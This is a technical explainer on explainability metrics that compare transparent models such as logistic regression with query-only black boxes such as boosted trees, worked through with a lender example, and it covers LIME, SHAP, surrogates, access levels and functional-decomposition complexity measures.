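# Explainability metrics that compare transparent and black-box models without access to their parameters

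## Transparent models, black boxes and access by queries

An explainability metric is a numerical measure of how easily people can understand a predictive model, or of how good an explanation of its outputs is. Developers use such metrics to choose between models, and auditors use them to examine models that others built. Models of different kinds are harder to compare. One may be a short formula, while another may be a set of several hundred decision trees whose owner lets outsiders only submit inputs and see outputs. A metric that has to work for both can rely only on the prediction function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that any such model computes.

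A consumer lender, for example, wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. Its staff have built a logistic regression whose coefficients they can read. A vendor offers a model made of boosted trees but does not disclose the trees, so the lender can only submit an application and receive a probability of default. The lender wants to know which model it can explain better to its risk managers and to refused applicants, whom US law entitles to a statement of reasons.

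*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for such a pair, though the researchers had direct access to both models. They trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, with 24 features per applicant. About one loan in seven ended in default. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model singles out defaulters, was 0.27 for the logistic regression and 0.38 for the trees; random guessing would score about 0.14. The widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and payers, a standard measure in credit scoring, was about 29 percentage points for the regression and 40 for the trees.

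Other work also finds that ensembles predict better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) calls the usual margin over logistic regression material but not overwhelming. A lender that stays with the readable model therefore gives up meaningful predictive performance and would want to know what it gets in return.

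### Readable and unreadable models

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. With few terms, the model is transparent, meaning that its own structure can serve as its explanation. A short decision tree, which sends each applicant through a few yes-or-no questions, is also transparent.

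Boosting combines small, readable trees into a model that few people can follow. It fits hundreds of trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. The model also has no table of coefficients that a lender could give to a regulator.

People use "black box" both for a model that nobody can follow and for one whose internals the owner withholds. The vendor's trees are black boxes in both senses, so most readers still couldn't follow them if the vendor published them. A logistic regression with secret coefficients is a black box only in the second sense. Transparent models can also become hard to follow as they grow. Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, point out that a logistic regression with more than 500 attributes still generates its own explanations, but that they are hard to interpret.

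### Levels of access

What the lender can compute about the trees depends on what the vendor releases.

| What the vendor releases | Example | What the lender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, and gradients where the model has them | Every split point and leaf value | Recompute the model exactly |
| Output scores | "0.19 chance of default" | Measure how far a changed input moves the output |
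| Labels only | "Approve" | See whether a changed input flips the decision |
| The vendor's own explanations | "Refused because of high debt" | Check the stated reasons against the outputs |

Query access means the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, as scores or as labels, without access to the model's parameters or its gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. A metric that uses only labels can miss changes in the score. If the vendor refuses everyone who scores above 0.20, an applicant whose score rises from 0.04 to 0.19 gets the same label before and after, so such a metric detects no change.

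Writers on auditing usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as queries only, grey-box as a limited view of the internals, and white-box as full access, including weights and gradients. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which adds documents, data and code. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, base three access levels on the same terms. But in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means logs, prompts and deployment settings, with no view of the model's internals. Because the meaning of "grey-box" varies, it is safer to list what the outsider receives.

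*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Crash-testing is useful because it examines the product that people will use and lets the tester stage situations that have not yet occurred.

Explanations from the provider are hard to place in this ranking, because they add information only if the provider is honest. *The Bouncer Problem* (2019) presents a method for generating explanations that hide a classifier's use of any chosen features, and proves that a person who makes a single request cannot detect the deception.

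### Five ways to explain a prediction

In a toy model, the log-odds of default equal −3, plus 0.08 times the debt ratio in percent, plus 0.5 times the number of late payments. An applicant with a debt ratio of 30 and two late payments gets −3 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 0.4, or a probability of about 0.60. Geng and colleagues interpret their logistic regression this way, multiplying each feature's coefficient by its value to get its contribution. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the model's log-odds. For this applicant, the debt ratio contributes more than twice as much as late payments.

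**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled among the applicants, which removes the feature's information about the outcome. Suppose shuffling the debt ratio raises the trees' error from 0.10 to 0.14. Stevens and De Smedt take the difference, 0.04. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, take the ratio, 1.4, and call it model reliance. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, while 2 means that shuffling it doubles the error. Both versions require the true outcomes as well as queries, so an auditor without repayment records cannot compute them. Fisher and colleagues also stress that two models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so the results for the lender's two models may both be correct even if they differ.

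Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, a method for explaining one prediction at a time, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME generates variations on the applicant, queries the model on each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the original, and fits a linear model with few terms to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The choice of how near a variation must be to count as close can change the explanation considerably. Suppose the vendor's trees return 0.10 for debt ratios below 34 percent and 0.30 above. For an applicant right at the threshold, a line through queries at 32 and 36 percent rises by 0.05 per percentage point, while a line through queries at 24 and 44 percent rises by 0.01. LIME also draws its variations at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations.

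*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In its common form, the method fixes some of the applicant's features, fills in the rest from other applicants, and averages the model's outputs. A feature's SHAP value is the amount that fixing it adds to this average, averaged over every order in which the features could be fixed. Suppose the average prediction is 0.10 with nothing fixed, 0.16 with the applicant's debt ratio fixed, 0.20 with the late payments fixed, and 0.40 with both fixed. The debt ratio adds 0.06 if it is fixed first and 0.20 if it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is 0.13. The same calculation gives late payments 0.17, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40. With 24 features there are almost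 17 million subsets to average over, so programs that can only query the model use a sample of them.

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate another model's predictions. LIME fits one around a single applicant. Lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024) describe a global surrogate, which approximates the black box as a whole. The lender could query the vendor's tree-based model on 10,000 past applications and train a short decision tree on its answers rather than on who actually repaid. If the short tree gives the same decision as the vendor's model on 9,300 of them, its agreement is 93 percent.

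SHAP also requires caution, because the name covers several methods that need different kinds of access to the model. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, only queries the model. Linear SHAP uses the coefficients. Tree SHAP, as described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), uses the thresholds, the values at the nodes and the number of data samples under each node. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that Tree SHAP runs thousands of times faster than the query-only estimators and has no sampling error, which are strong reasons to use the model's internals.

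SHAP's *API Reference* lists separate explainers for trees, linear models and deep networks, as well as explainers that accept any function. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) uses the linear explainer for a logistic regression and switches automatically to the tree explainer when the main model is tree-based. Two columns headed "SHAP" may therefore come from different algorithms. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that one variant of Tree SHAP can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

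Even on a transparent model, SHAP and coefficient times value can rank features differently. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. If the average applicant in the toy example has a debt ratio of 25 and 0.5 late payments, debt gets 0.08 × 5 = 0.40 and late payments get 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which reverses the order given by coefficient times value. Both methods are valid, but coefficient times value measures from zero, while SHAP measures from the average applicant. Geng and colleagues used coefficient times value for their regression and SHAP for their trees. Each is a natural choice for its model taken alone, but the two sets of numbers share a starting point only if every feature has an average of zero.

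### What a metric can score

Some metrics score the prediction function itself, for instance by counting how often the predicted risk jumps as the debt ratio rises. These can be computed without an explanation. Others score the explanation, for instance by counting the features it names. The rest score how well the explanation fits the prediction function, as the surrogate tree's 93 percent agreement does.

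Confusing the simplicity of an explanation with that of a model leads to odd conclusions. A list of four reasons for one of the vendor's refusals is shorter than a regression with 24 terms, so a metric that counts features in explanations will rate the black box as simpler. Stevens and De Smedt openly accept that, under their definition, the explanations of a deep neural network can be more interpretable than those of a logistic regression. This result is legitimate as a statement about explanations, but it would be wrong as a statement about models.

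Complexity is how much a reader must take in to follow a model or an explanation, while faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Stevens and De Smedt illustrate the difference with a rain forecast. The explanation "If the grass is green, it will rain" is very simple but unfaithful, because the forecast did not depend on the grass. LIME's objective also separates the two, with one term penalising a poor match to the model and another penalising complexity. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, likewise require a good explanation to be both intelligible and accurate about the model's behaviour.

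Stevens and De Smedt add that matching the model's predictions is not enough for faithfulness, since an explanation can produce the same outputs in a different way. For example, the vendor's trees might use income while the lender's surrogate uses postcode, which is closely correlated with income. The surrogate could agree with the trees on nearly every real applicant and still give the wrong reason. A few queries that change income but not postcode would reveal the error.

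A transparent model does not have this problem. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and such an explanation is faithful by construction. The trees have no equivalent explanation that a person could read.

### Model-agnostic and comparable

A metric is model-agnostic if anyone can compute it for any model using only queries. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) lists as an advantage of model-agnostic methods that people can compare models by applying the same method to each. The same procedure does produce a number for each model, but a higher number may not mean the same thing for both.

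Permutation importance can rank two models in opposite orders depending on whether it is calculated as a difference or a ratio of errors. Shuffling the debt ratio raised the trees' error from 0.10 to 0.14. If the same shuffle raised the logistic regression's error from 0.20 to 0.25, the regression would rely on debt more by difference (0.05 against 0.04), but the trees would rely on it more by ratio (1.4 against 1.25). Both calculations are model-agnostic, but their rankings differ because the models started from different levels of error.

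Units and explainers cause similar problems. A SHAP value of 0.4 means something different in log-odds than in probability. If LIME's explanation of the trees gets a low faithfulness score while the regression's coefficients get a high one, LIME may be the cause, and a better explainer might close the gap without any change to the trees.

Encoding, which turns raw data into a model's input features, can distort a comparison before any explainer runs. Geng and colleagues split home ownership into four columns (mortgage, own, rent and others) for both models, then added the four contributions together before ranking the features. A lender that treated its own regression this way, but not the vendor's trees, could count the same fact about an applicant as one reason for one model and four for the other.

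## Why many explainability metrics cannot compare model families

Stevens and De Smedt write that they designed their own metrics because many existing ones depend on a model's parameters or cannot compare transparent models with black boxes. Such metrics can have several separate faults, only some of which full access to the model would fix. A metric may count something that only one family has, need gradients or layers, or require someone to retrain the model. It may score a model by its family's reputation instead of measuring anything. Its scores may also differ because the models received differently encoded data or different explainers.

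### Units that belong to one family

Model size is often used as a proxy for complexity. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) lists the number of rules, the depth of a tree and the number of non-zero coefficients as the usual measures. Each works within its own model family. But these counts can't show whether a logistic regression with 24 coefficients is simpler than a tree of depth 6, because a logistic regression has no depth and a tree has no coefficients.

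The units can disagree even about a single model. A full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, and each path to a leaf amounts to a rule, so its size is either 4 or 16. This matters for the formula that Islam and colleagues propose as a model-agnostic score:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Here Nᵢ is the number of inputs, Nₒ is the number of pieces of information in the explanation, I is the strength of interaction between them (from 0 to 1), and each weight is one third by default. They suggest using properties such as tree depth or the length of a rule list for Nₒ. With 24 inputs and an interaction of 0.2, the tree scores 0.36 if Nₒ is its depth and 0.30 if Nₒ is its number of rules. The formula applies to any model, but the units of Nₒ still depend on the model family.

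*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) adds that a tree's total number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path a single prediction follows. A full tree of depth 6 has 127 nodes but applies only six tests to each applicant. A risk manager who has to approve the whole model cares about the number of nodes, while a refused applicant cares about the number of tests.

Some scores also depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (2020) uses an index that rises with the number of rules and their length. The simplest algorithm in the set gets a simplicity score of 1, and the others are scored relative to it. Adding an algorithm simpler than all of them therefore lowers their scores, even though their models are unchanged.

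The runtime operation count, which Islam and colleagues take from a 2019 study by Friedler and colleagues, comes closest to a shared unit in this group. It is the number of steps a reader would have to do mentally, which are arithmetic for a regression and true-or-false checks for a tree. A regression with 24 terms takes 48 multiplications and additions to reach the log-odds, while a tree of depth 6 takes six checks. But all operations count equally, even though multiplying 0.08 by 30 is harder than checking whether a debt ratio exceeds 34. Counting them also requires access to the model's structure, so the lender could not do it for the vendor's trees.

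The sizes of different types of explanation are also hard to compare. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of automatic metrics for explanations, finds that researchers measure an explanation's size in nodes, rules, relevant features, examples or words, depending on its type. The review mentions one unit that applies to every explanation, file size in bytes, but this depends partly on the file format, which has little to do with a reader's effort.

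### A benchmark that compared size only within families

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no classification on 216 real-world datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. They encountered the problem of units even though all the methods were of kinds that researchers call interpretable and the team had every parameter. They concluded that interpretability is "not directly comparable across heterogeneous model classes." They compared the methods mainly on predictive performance, generalization and training time, and compared size only within two families.

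For linear models, Billa and colleagues counted the coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.000001. Lasso, which uses a penalty to push many coefficients to zero, kept fewer terms than ordinary linear regression. Polynomial regression with the same penalty had many more terms, because it adds powers and products of the original features. Billa and colleagues note that these terms are also harder to read, so a plain count understates the polynomial model's complexity even compared with other linear models.

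For trees, the metric was the number of nodes. An algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly lower predictive performance, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

These counts cover only five methods. They leave out explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Those two had the best overall scores at predicting quantities, but a reader can't use the counts to judge which is easier to understand. The omission seems reasonable, since any rule for converting between nodes and coefficients would have been arbitrary.

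### Gradients, layers and retraining

Other metrics need components that only neural networks have. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a healthcare case study, includes a Model Transparency Score that uses the number of parameters, layers and attention heads (the parts of a network that weight its inputs). A decision tree has no layers or attention heads. The framework adds this score to others in a weighted sum, so its overall interpretability score also depends on components that a decision tree lacks.

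Gradient-based metrics are unsuitable for trees even when the owner discloses everything. A tree's output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A metric that checks explanations against gradients would therefore rate every feature of the vendor's model as irrelevant. Stevens and De Smedt cite a study that used such a check and found no correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance. A ranking made by leaving out one attribute at a time agreed better with the gradients, and it can be computed from queries to the model alone.

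*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 explainers on neural networks for images and 3D data. Fourteen ran on every architecture, but the three that read attention weights ran only on Transformers, so the restriction can apply between types of neural network as well. One of the paper's 20 metrics, Relative Representation Stability, compares changes in an explanation with changes in the network's internal activations. A related metric, Relative Input Stability, uses changes in the input instead, so it doesn't need the activations.

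The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. If an explanation hardly changes, it probably did not depend on what the network had learned. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, consider such tests more useful for deep learning, where the parameter structure is central to the explanation. The test is uninformative for a logistic regression that serves as its own explanation, because the coefficients are the explanation and randomising them automatically changes it.

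Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deletes an explanation's highest-ranked features from the training data, retrains the model from scratch and measures how much its performance falls. A large fall is evidence for the explanation. The lender cannot do this with the vendor's model because it has neither the training data nor the training procedure.

Even with both, ROAR would not treat the two families alike. Suppose the data contain debt, income and the ratio between them, and the explanations for both models rank the ratio first. After the ratio is removed, boosted trees can approximate it from the two amounts, while a logistic regression can only add them up with fixed weights. The regression's performance would probably fall further, so its explanation would get a better score. The difference in scores would come from how well each family recovers lost information, and both explanations might be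 equally accurate.

### Reputation in place of measurement

In some metrics, the rater's beliefs about model families can affect the score. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including transparency and faithfulness. The prompt contains the explanation, the type of model and the name of the explainer. For explanations of single predictions, it also gives the prediction and some of the input values.

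The judge can't query the model, so its faithfulness rating reflects how faithful the explanation looks. Because the prompt names the type of model, a judge that associates logistic regression with transparency could rate its explanations higher because of the name. The ratings' fairly strong rank correlation with human ratings (0.69) doesn't rule out this problem, since people may hold the same beliefs about model families. A direct test would be to show the judge the same explanation under two model names and see whether the ratings change.

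A model family's reputation for transparency holds only up to a certain model size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that no linear model, rule system or decision tree is intrinsically interpretable, and that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Encodings and explainers

The number of features a model uses is hard to compare across families because it can depend on how the data are encoded. Stevens and De Smedt work with records of business processes, such as the successive steps of a loan application. A common encoding replaces each numeric attribute that changes during the process with five summaries: its minimum, maximum, mean, sum and standard deviation. A recurrent neural network reads the steps in order and does not need the summaries. One attribute can therefore count as five features in a logistic regression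 and as one in the network.

Scores without an explicit count have the same weakness. Pereira and colleagues measure complexity by the entropy of an explanation, which is 0 when one feature gets all the credit and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of features, when all get equal credit. Suppose home ownership accounts for an entire prediction. As a single column, it gives an entropy of 0. If the encoding splits it into four columns that share the credit equally, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the maximum doesn't solve this, because in a model with 24 columns after the split, the score would still be about 0.44 instead of 0.

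Explainers can distort a comparison just as much. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes an error, caught during development, in which LIME's output was read under the wrong key, reversing every local model. LIME's agreement with the black box went from positive to negative, worse than always predicting the average, even though the black box had not changed.

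Pereira and colleagues reduce both risks by preparing the data in the same way for every model and using three explainers that work on all of them: LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which removes or replaces one feature at a time. They avoid the versions of SHAP made for trees, linear models or neural networks. This is sensible, but a shared explainer can still suit one family better. LIME fits straight lines, which match the log-odds of a logistic regression more easily than the jumps in a tree's output. The range of some faithfulness scores also depends on the model.

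### How the reviews classify metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics from 362 publications and merged them into 41 groups. They classified each group by the quality it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and how far it depends on or intervenes in the model and data. The third criterion has five levels.

| What the metric requires | Number of groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation and the input only | 13 | Size of the explanation |
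| The model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | Agreement between a surrogate and the model |
| Changed inputs | 7 | Removing features in order of importance |
| A changed or retrained model | 6 | Randomising the weights |
| Special data or a special type of model | 2 | Synthetic data with known reasons |

The classification does not show exactly how many metrics need access to a model's internals, because its second level covers both outputs and activations. Of the six groups that change the model, two alter its weights and four retrain it. Dembinsky and colleagues say that most metrics are model-agnostic, with a few exceptions. This evidence suggests that lack of access to internals rules out only a minority of metrics.

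A larger obstacle is that many metrics are designed to evaluate explanations of black boxes. Eighteen of the 41 groups directly target fidelity, the review's term for faithfulness, and three more do so in part. Fidelity compares an explanation with a separate model. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest replacing fidelity with predictive performance for directly interpretable models. That is reasonable for evaluating such a model alone, but not for comparing it with a black box. A surrogate might agree with the vendor's trees on 93 percent of applications, while the lender's regression predicts 86 percent of repayments correctly. The seven-point gap would be meaningless because the first figure measures agreement with a model and the second agreement with what borrowers did.

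Pereira and colleagues sort the 27 metrics in Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, by the property they test: nine for faithfulness, six for localisation, four for robustness, three for complexity, three for formal axioms and two based on randomisation. They regard the localisation, axiomatic and randomisation metrics as less suitable for comparing general-purpose explainers on tabular data, which leaves 16. Some of those still need adapting. To use one faithfulness metric made for images, they had to reshape each table row so that the software would treat its features as pixels.

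*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) derives requirements for metrics from the European Union's proposed AI Act, including that they be model-agnostic. It reports that developers had tested all the metrics it considered only on very specific applications and technologies. A metric can therefore be model-agnostic by definition even if no one has shown that it works across model families.

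### Two models with identical outputs

A metric that only queries models needs no parameters, gradients or retraining, but it cannot distinguish two models that always return the same output. For example, a tree with a single question might return 0.30 if an applicant's debt ratio is above 34 percent and 0.10 otherwise. A small neural network returns the same output for every applicant if it computes 0.10 + 0.20u, where u is a unit that outputs 1 when the ratio is above 34 percent and 0 otherwise.

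Larger gaps in size are just as easy to produce. Anyone can copy a short tree 500 times, divide the leaf values by 500 and sum the copies. The resulting ensemble has 500 times as many nodes but the same prediction function.

No score computed from queries alone can tell such models apart. Let S be the score, x₁ to xₙ the inputs submitted, and R the rule that turns the answers into a number. The proof takes one line:

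If f(x) = g(x) for every x, then S(f) = R(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) = R(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)) = S(g).

The result also holds when each query depends on earlier answers, because identical answers lead to the same next query. If the method picks inputs at random, the two models get the same score whenever the random choices are the same. The scores still match if the metric also uses the true outcomes, as permutation importance does. They also match if it uses an explainer that only queries the model, such as LIME or Kernel SHAP, since the explainer would produce the same explanation for both models.

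A query-only score cannot measure transparency itself. The score may still correlate with transparency, because a short tree always computes a function with few steps, but a network can compute the same function. A good simplicity score suggests that someone could write the model in a readable form, but it doesn't show whether the owner has done so.

Whether a score's failure to reflect a model's internal form is a defect depends on the question. An applicant who asks how far the predicted risk would fall if they paid off some debt should get the same answer from two models with identical outputs, so a score that ignores internal form suits that purpose. Pereira and colleagues list implementation invariance, which requires identical explanations for models with identical outputs, among the formal properties that researchers test.

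The lender's choice is different because its staff can read the one-question tree but not the network. They can see how the tree would treat applicants nobody has tried before they use it, but they can only submit cases to the network through an interface. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work showing that two models with the same external behaviour can have radically different inner workings. Queries cannot reveal which of two such models the vendor is running.

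### Submitting the model as its own explanation

A metric can account for transparency if it takes two inputs: a model that the auditor can only query, and an explanation that the auditor can read in full. For a transparent model, the explanation can be the model itself. Two models with the same prediction function can then get different scores because their explanations differ.

In the example, the tree's owner submits the tree itself, which has one question and two leaves, as the explanation. It agrees with the model on every application the auditor tries. The network's owner submits a straight line from LIME, which cannot reproduce the jump at 34 percent and so gets a lower faithfulness score. The auditor doesn't need access to the network's weights, and uses the tree's threshold only because the tree's owner included it in the explanation.

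The owner of the network could submit the one-question tree and get the same score as the owner of the tree. That seems fair, since both have supplied a complete and readable description of what their model computes. However, an auditor who knows that the deployed model is the tree can be certain the explanation is accurate, while an auditor who can't see the model knows only that the explanation matched it on the inputs tried.

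This approach gives every transparent model a perfect faithfulness score, so the comparison between two of them depends entirely on complexity. But when owners submit whole models as explanations, complexity is again measured in different units, with 24 coefficients for one model and 16 leaves for the other.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations into predictors and measures how well they predict, which puts explanations and transparent models on one scale. In its tests, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, a transparent model that adds up one smooth curve per feature reached 0.900, and the predictor derived from explanations came close to the black box. However, the paper acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish an informative explanation from a comprehensible one. A table of 10,000 numbers would score as well as a tree with three leaves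 if both led to the same predictions.

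## Measuring complexity from predictions alone

When owners submit whole models as explanations, the auditor may have to compare the number of coefficients in a linear model with the number of leaves in a decision tree. Measuring the complexity of the prediction function avoids this, because every model has a prediction function. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposed three such measures: how many features a model uses, how strongly they interact, and how complicated each feature's own effect is. An auditor can compute all three from queries and a sample of realistic inputs, without knowing the true outcomes.

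### Splitting a prediction into effects

The measures build on functional decomposition, which writes a prediction function as a sum of simpler functions:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average prediction. Each fⱼ is a main effect, a curve that shows how the prediction moves with one feature. Each fⱼₖ is an interaction, the part that depends on two features jointly, and later terms involve three features or more. The full sum has a term for every subset of the features, which is far too many to read. Molnar and colleagues therefore keep only the constant and the main effects, and put everything else into a single remainder, IA(x):

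f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + IA(x)

To draw the curves, they use accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced for plotting how a black box responds to each feature. For the debt ratio, the lender would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the range of debt ratios into intervals that hold about equally many applicants.
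2. Query the model twice for each applicant, with the debt ratio set to the upper and then the lower end of that applicant's interval and everything else unchanged.
3. Average the differences between the two answers within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval upwards, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean over the applicants is zero.

The method also works for trees because it uses differences instead of gradients. The one-question tree from the previous section returns 0.10 for debt ratios up to 34 percent and 0.30 above. Suppose the intervals 14 to 24, 24 to 34, 34 to 44 and 44 to 54 percent each contain the same number of applicants. The average differences are 0, 0, 0.20 and 0, so the accumulated curve is 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.20. Subtracting its mean gives −0.10, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Adding the average prediction of 0.20 recovers the tree's two outputs,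 0.10 and 0.30, exactly.

An older method, partial dependence, sets the debt ratio to the same value for every applicant, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. If features are correlated, this creates applicants unlike any in the data, and a flexible model's predictions for them may be arbitrary. Apley tested ALE and partial dependence with two features that were nearly equal in every case and an outcome of x₁ + x₂². For a tree with 100 leaves fitted to 200 cases, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola, while the partial dependence curves were far off. With 10,000 applications and 24 features, ALE also takes fewer queries, at 480,000 compared with 12 million for partial dependence at 50 values per feature.

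Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) point out in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that the components can change without changing their sum. Every method therefore needs a further rule to choose the components, and that rule can affect the scores. One of their examples is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with both features standardised. Their own rule, which agrees with partial dependence, makes the main effect of x₁ a straight line. If the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, ALE instead gives the curve x₁ + 0.3(x₁² − 1).

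*Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) gives a reason to prefer ALE to partial dependence. It sets out six requirements for separating main effects from interactions. One is that a function of only some features must split into terms that involve those features alone. The paper shows that ALE meets all six requirements and that partial dependence does not.

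### Number of features used

A model uses a feature if changing that feature can change a prediction. To test this, Molnar and colleagues draw M cases from the data, replace the feature's value in each with a different value from another case, and compare the model's predictions before and after. If any of the M predictions changes, the feature counts as used. The score, NF, is the number of features used.

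They tested the count on housing data, using models whose features they knew. For linear models that used between 0 and 13 features, the count was always right. For decision trees that used 1, 2 or 4 features, the average error was 0.28 features with M = 10, 0.02 with M = 50 and zero with M = 500.

The procedure can only undercount features, since changing an unused feature can't alter a fixed model's prediction. In a linear model, every change to a used feature moves the output, but in a tree the new value may fall on the same side of the threshold, or the applicant's path may never test that feature. If only 2 percent of replacements change the prediction, the procedure misses the feature 82 percent of the time with M = 10, 36 percent with M = 50 and almost never with M = 500. A large ensemble can contain many such features, so a small M would understate the complexity of the vendor's trees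 more than that of the lender's regression.

Counting features at the interface also removes one of the encoding problems. If both models accept the same raw application, home ownership counts once for each, even if the vendor's model splits it into several columns internally. But the count doesn't reflect how much each feature affects the predictions, so a feature that changes one score in the third decimal place counts as much as the debt ratio.

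### Interaction strength

Let g(x) be the constant plus all the main effects. Interaction strength, or IAS, compares the error of g with the error of always predicting the average:

IAS = Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f₀)²

This is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the one-feature curves miss. A score of 0 means the curves reproduce the model completely.

The product f = x₁·x₂ gives the opposite result. Suppose each input is −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability. Raising x₁ from −1 to 1 changes the output by +2 when x₂ is 1 and by −2 when x₂ is −1. These changes average to zero, so the main effect of x₁ is flat. The same is true of x₂.

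| x₁ | x₂ | f | g | Squared error of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average prediction is also 0, so both sums equal 4 and IAS is 1. Yet a tree with two levels of questions and four leaves represents the rule exactly, and a person can describe it in a few words as returning 1 if the signs match and −1 if they don't.

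The same function can score differently on different data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages ρx₁ among cases with a given x₁, so accumulating it gives the curve ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. (Apley discusses this example but omits the division by 2 that the definition requires.) The resulting IAS is (1 − ρ²)² / (1 + ρ²), which is 1 when the inputs are independent, 0.45 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.02 when ρ is 0.9. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same sample of inputs.

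IAS also depends on the output scale. In the toy logistic regression from the first section, two late payments always add 1.0 to the log-odds, so IAS is 0 on that scale. On the probability scale, they raise the risk from 0.10 to 0.23 for an applicant with a debt ratio of 10, and from 0.35 to 0.60 for one with a ratio of 30. The effect of late payments on this scale depends on debt, so IAS is above 0. An auditor who receives probabilities can convert them to log-odds, but must convert both models' outputs.

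### Main effect complexity

The third measure, MEC, is the number of coefficients that someone would need to describe a typical main effect with straight segments. The procedure first fits one line to a feature's ALE curve. If the line explains less than 95 percent of the curve's variance, it adds breakpoints one at a time until the segments together explain enough or reach a set maximum. It then flattens any segment whose slope is unnecessary. For K segments, the score of feature j is

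MECⱼ = K + (number of segments with a slope) − 1

A straight line scores 1, and so does a single step, which has two flat segments. Two sloped segments score 3. A linear term and a tree with one split can therefore get the same score, which would not be possible if we counted coefficients or leaves.

The score for the whole model is an average weighted by the variance Vⱼ of each curve:

MEC = Σ Vⱼ·MECⱼ / Σ Vⱼ

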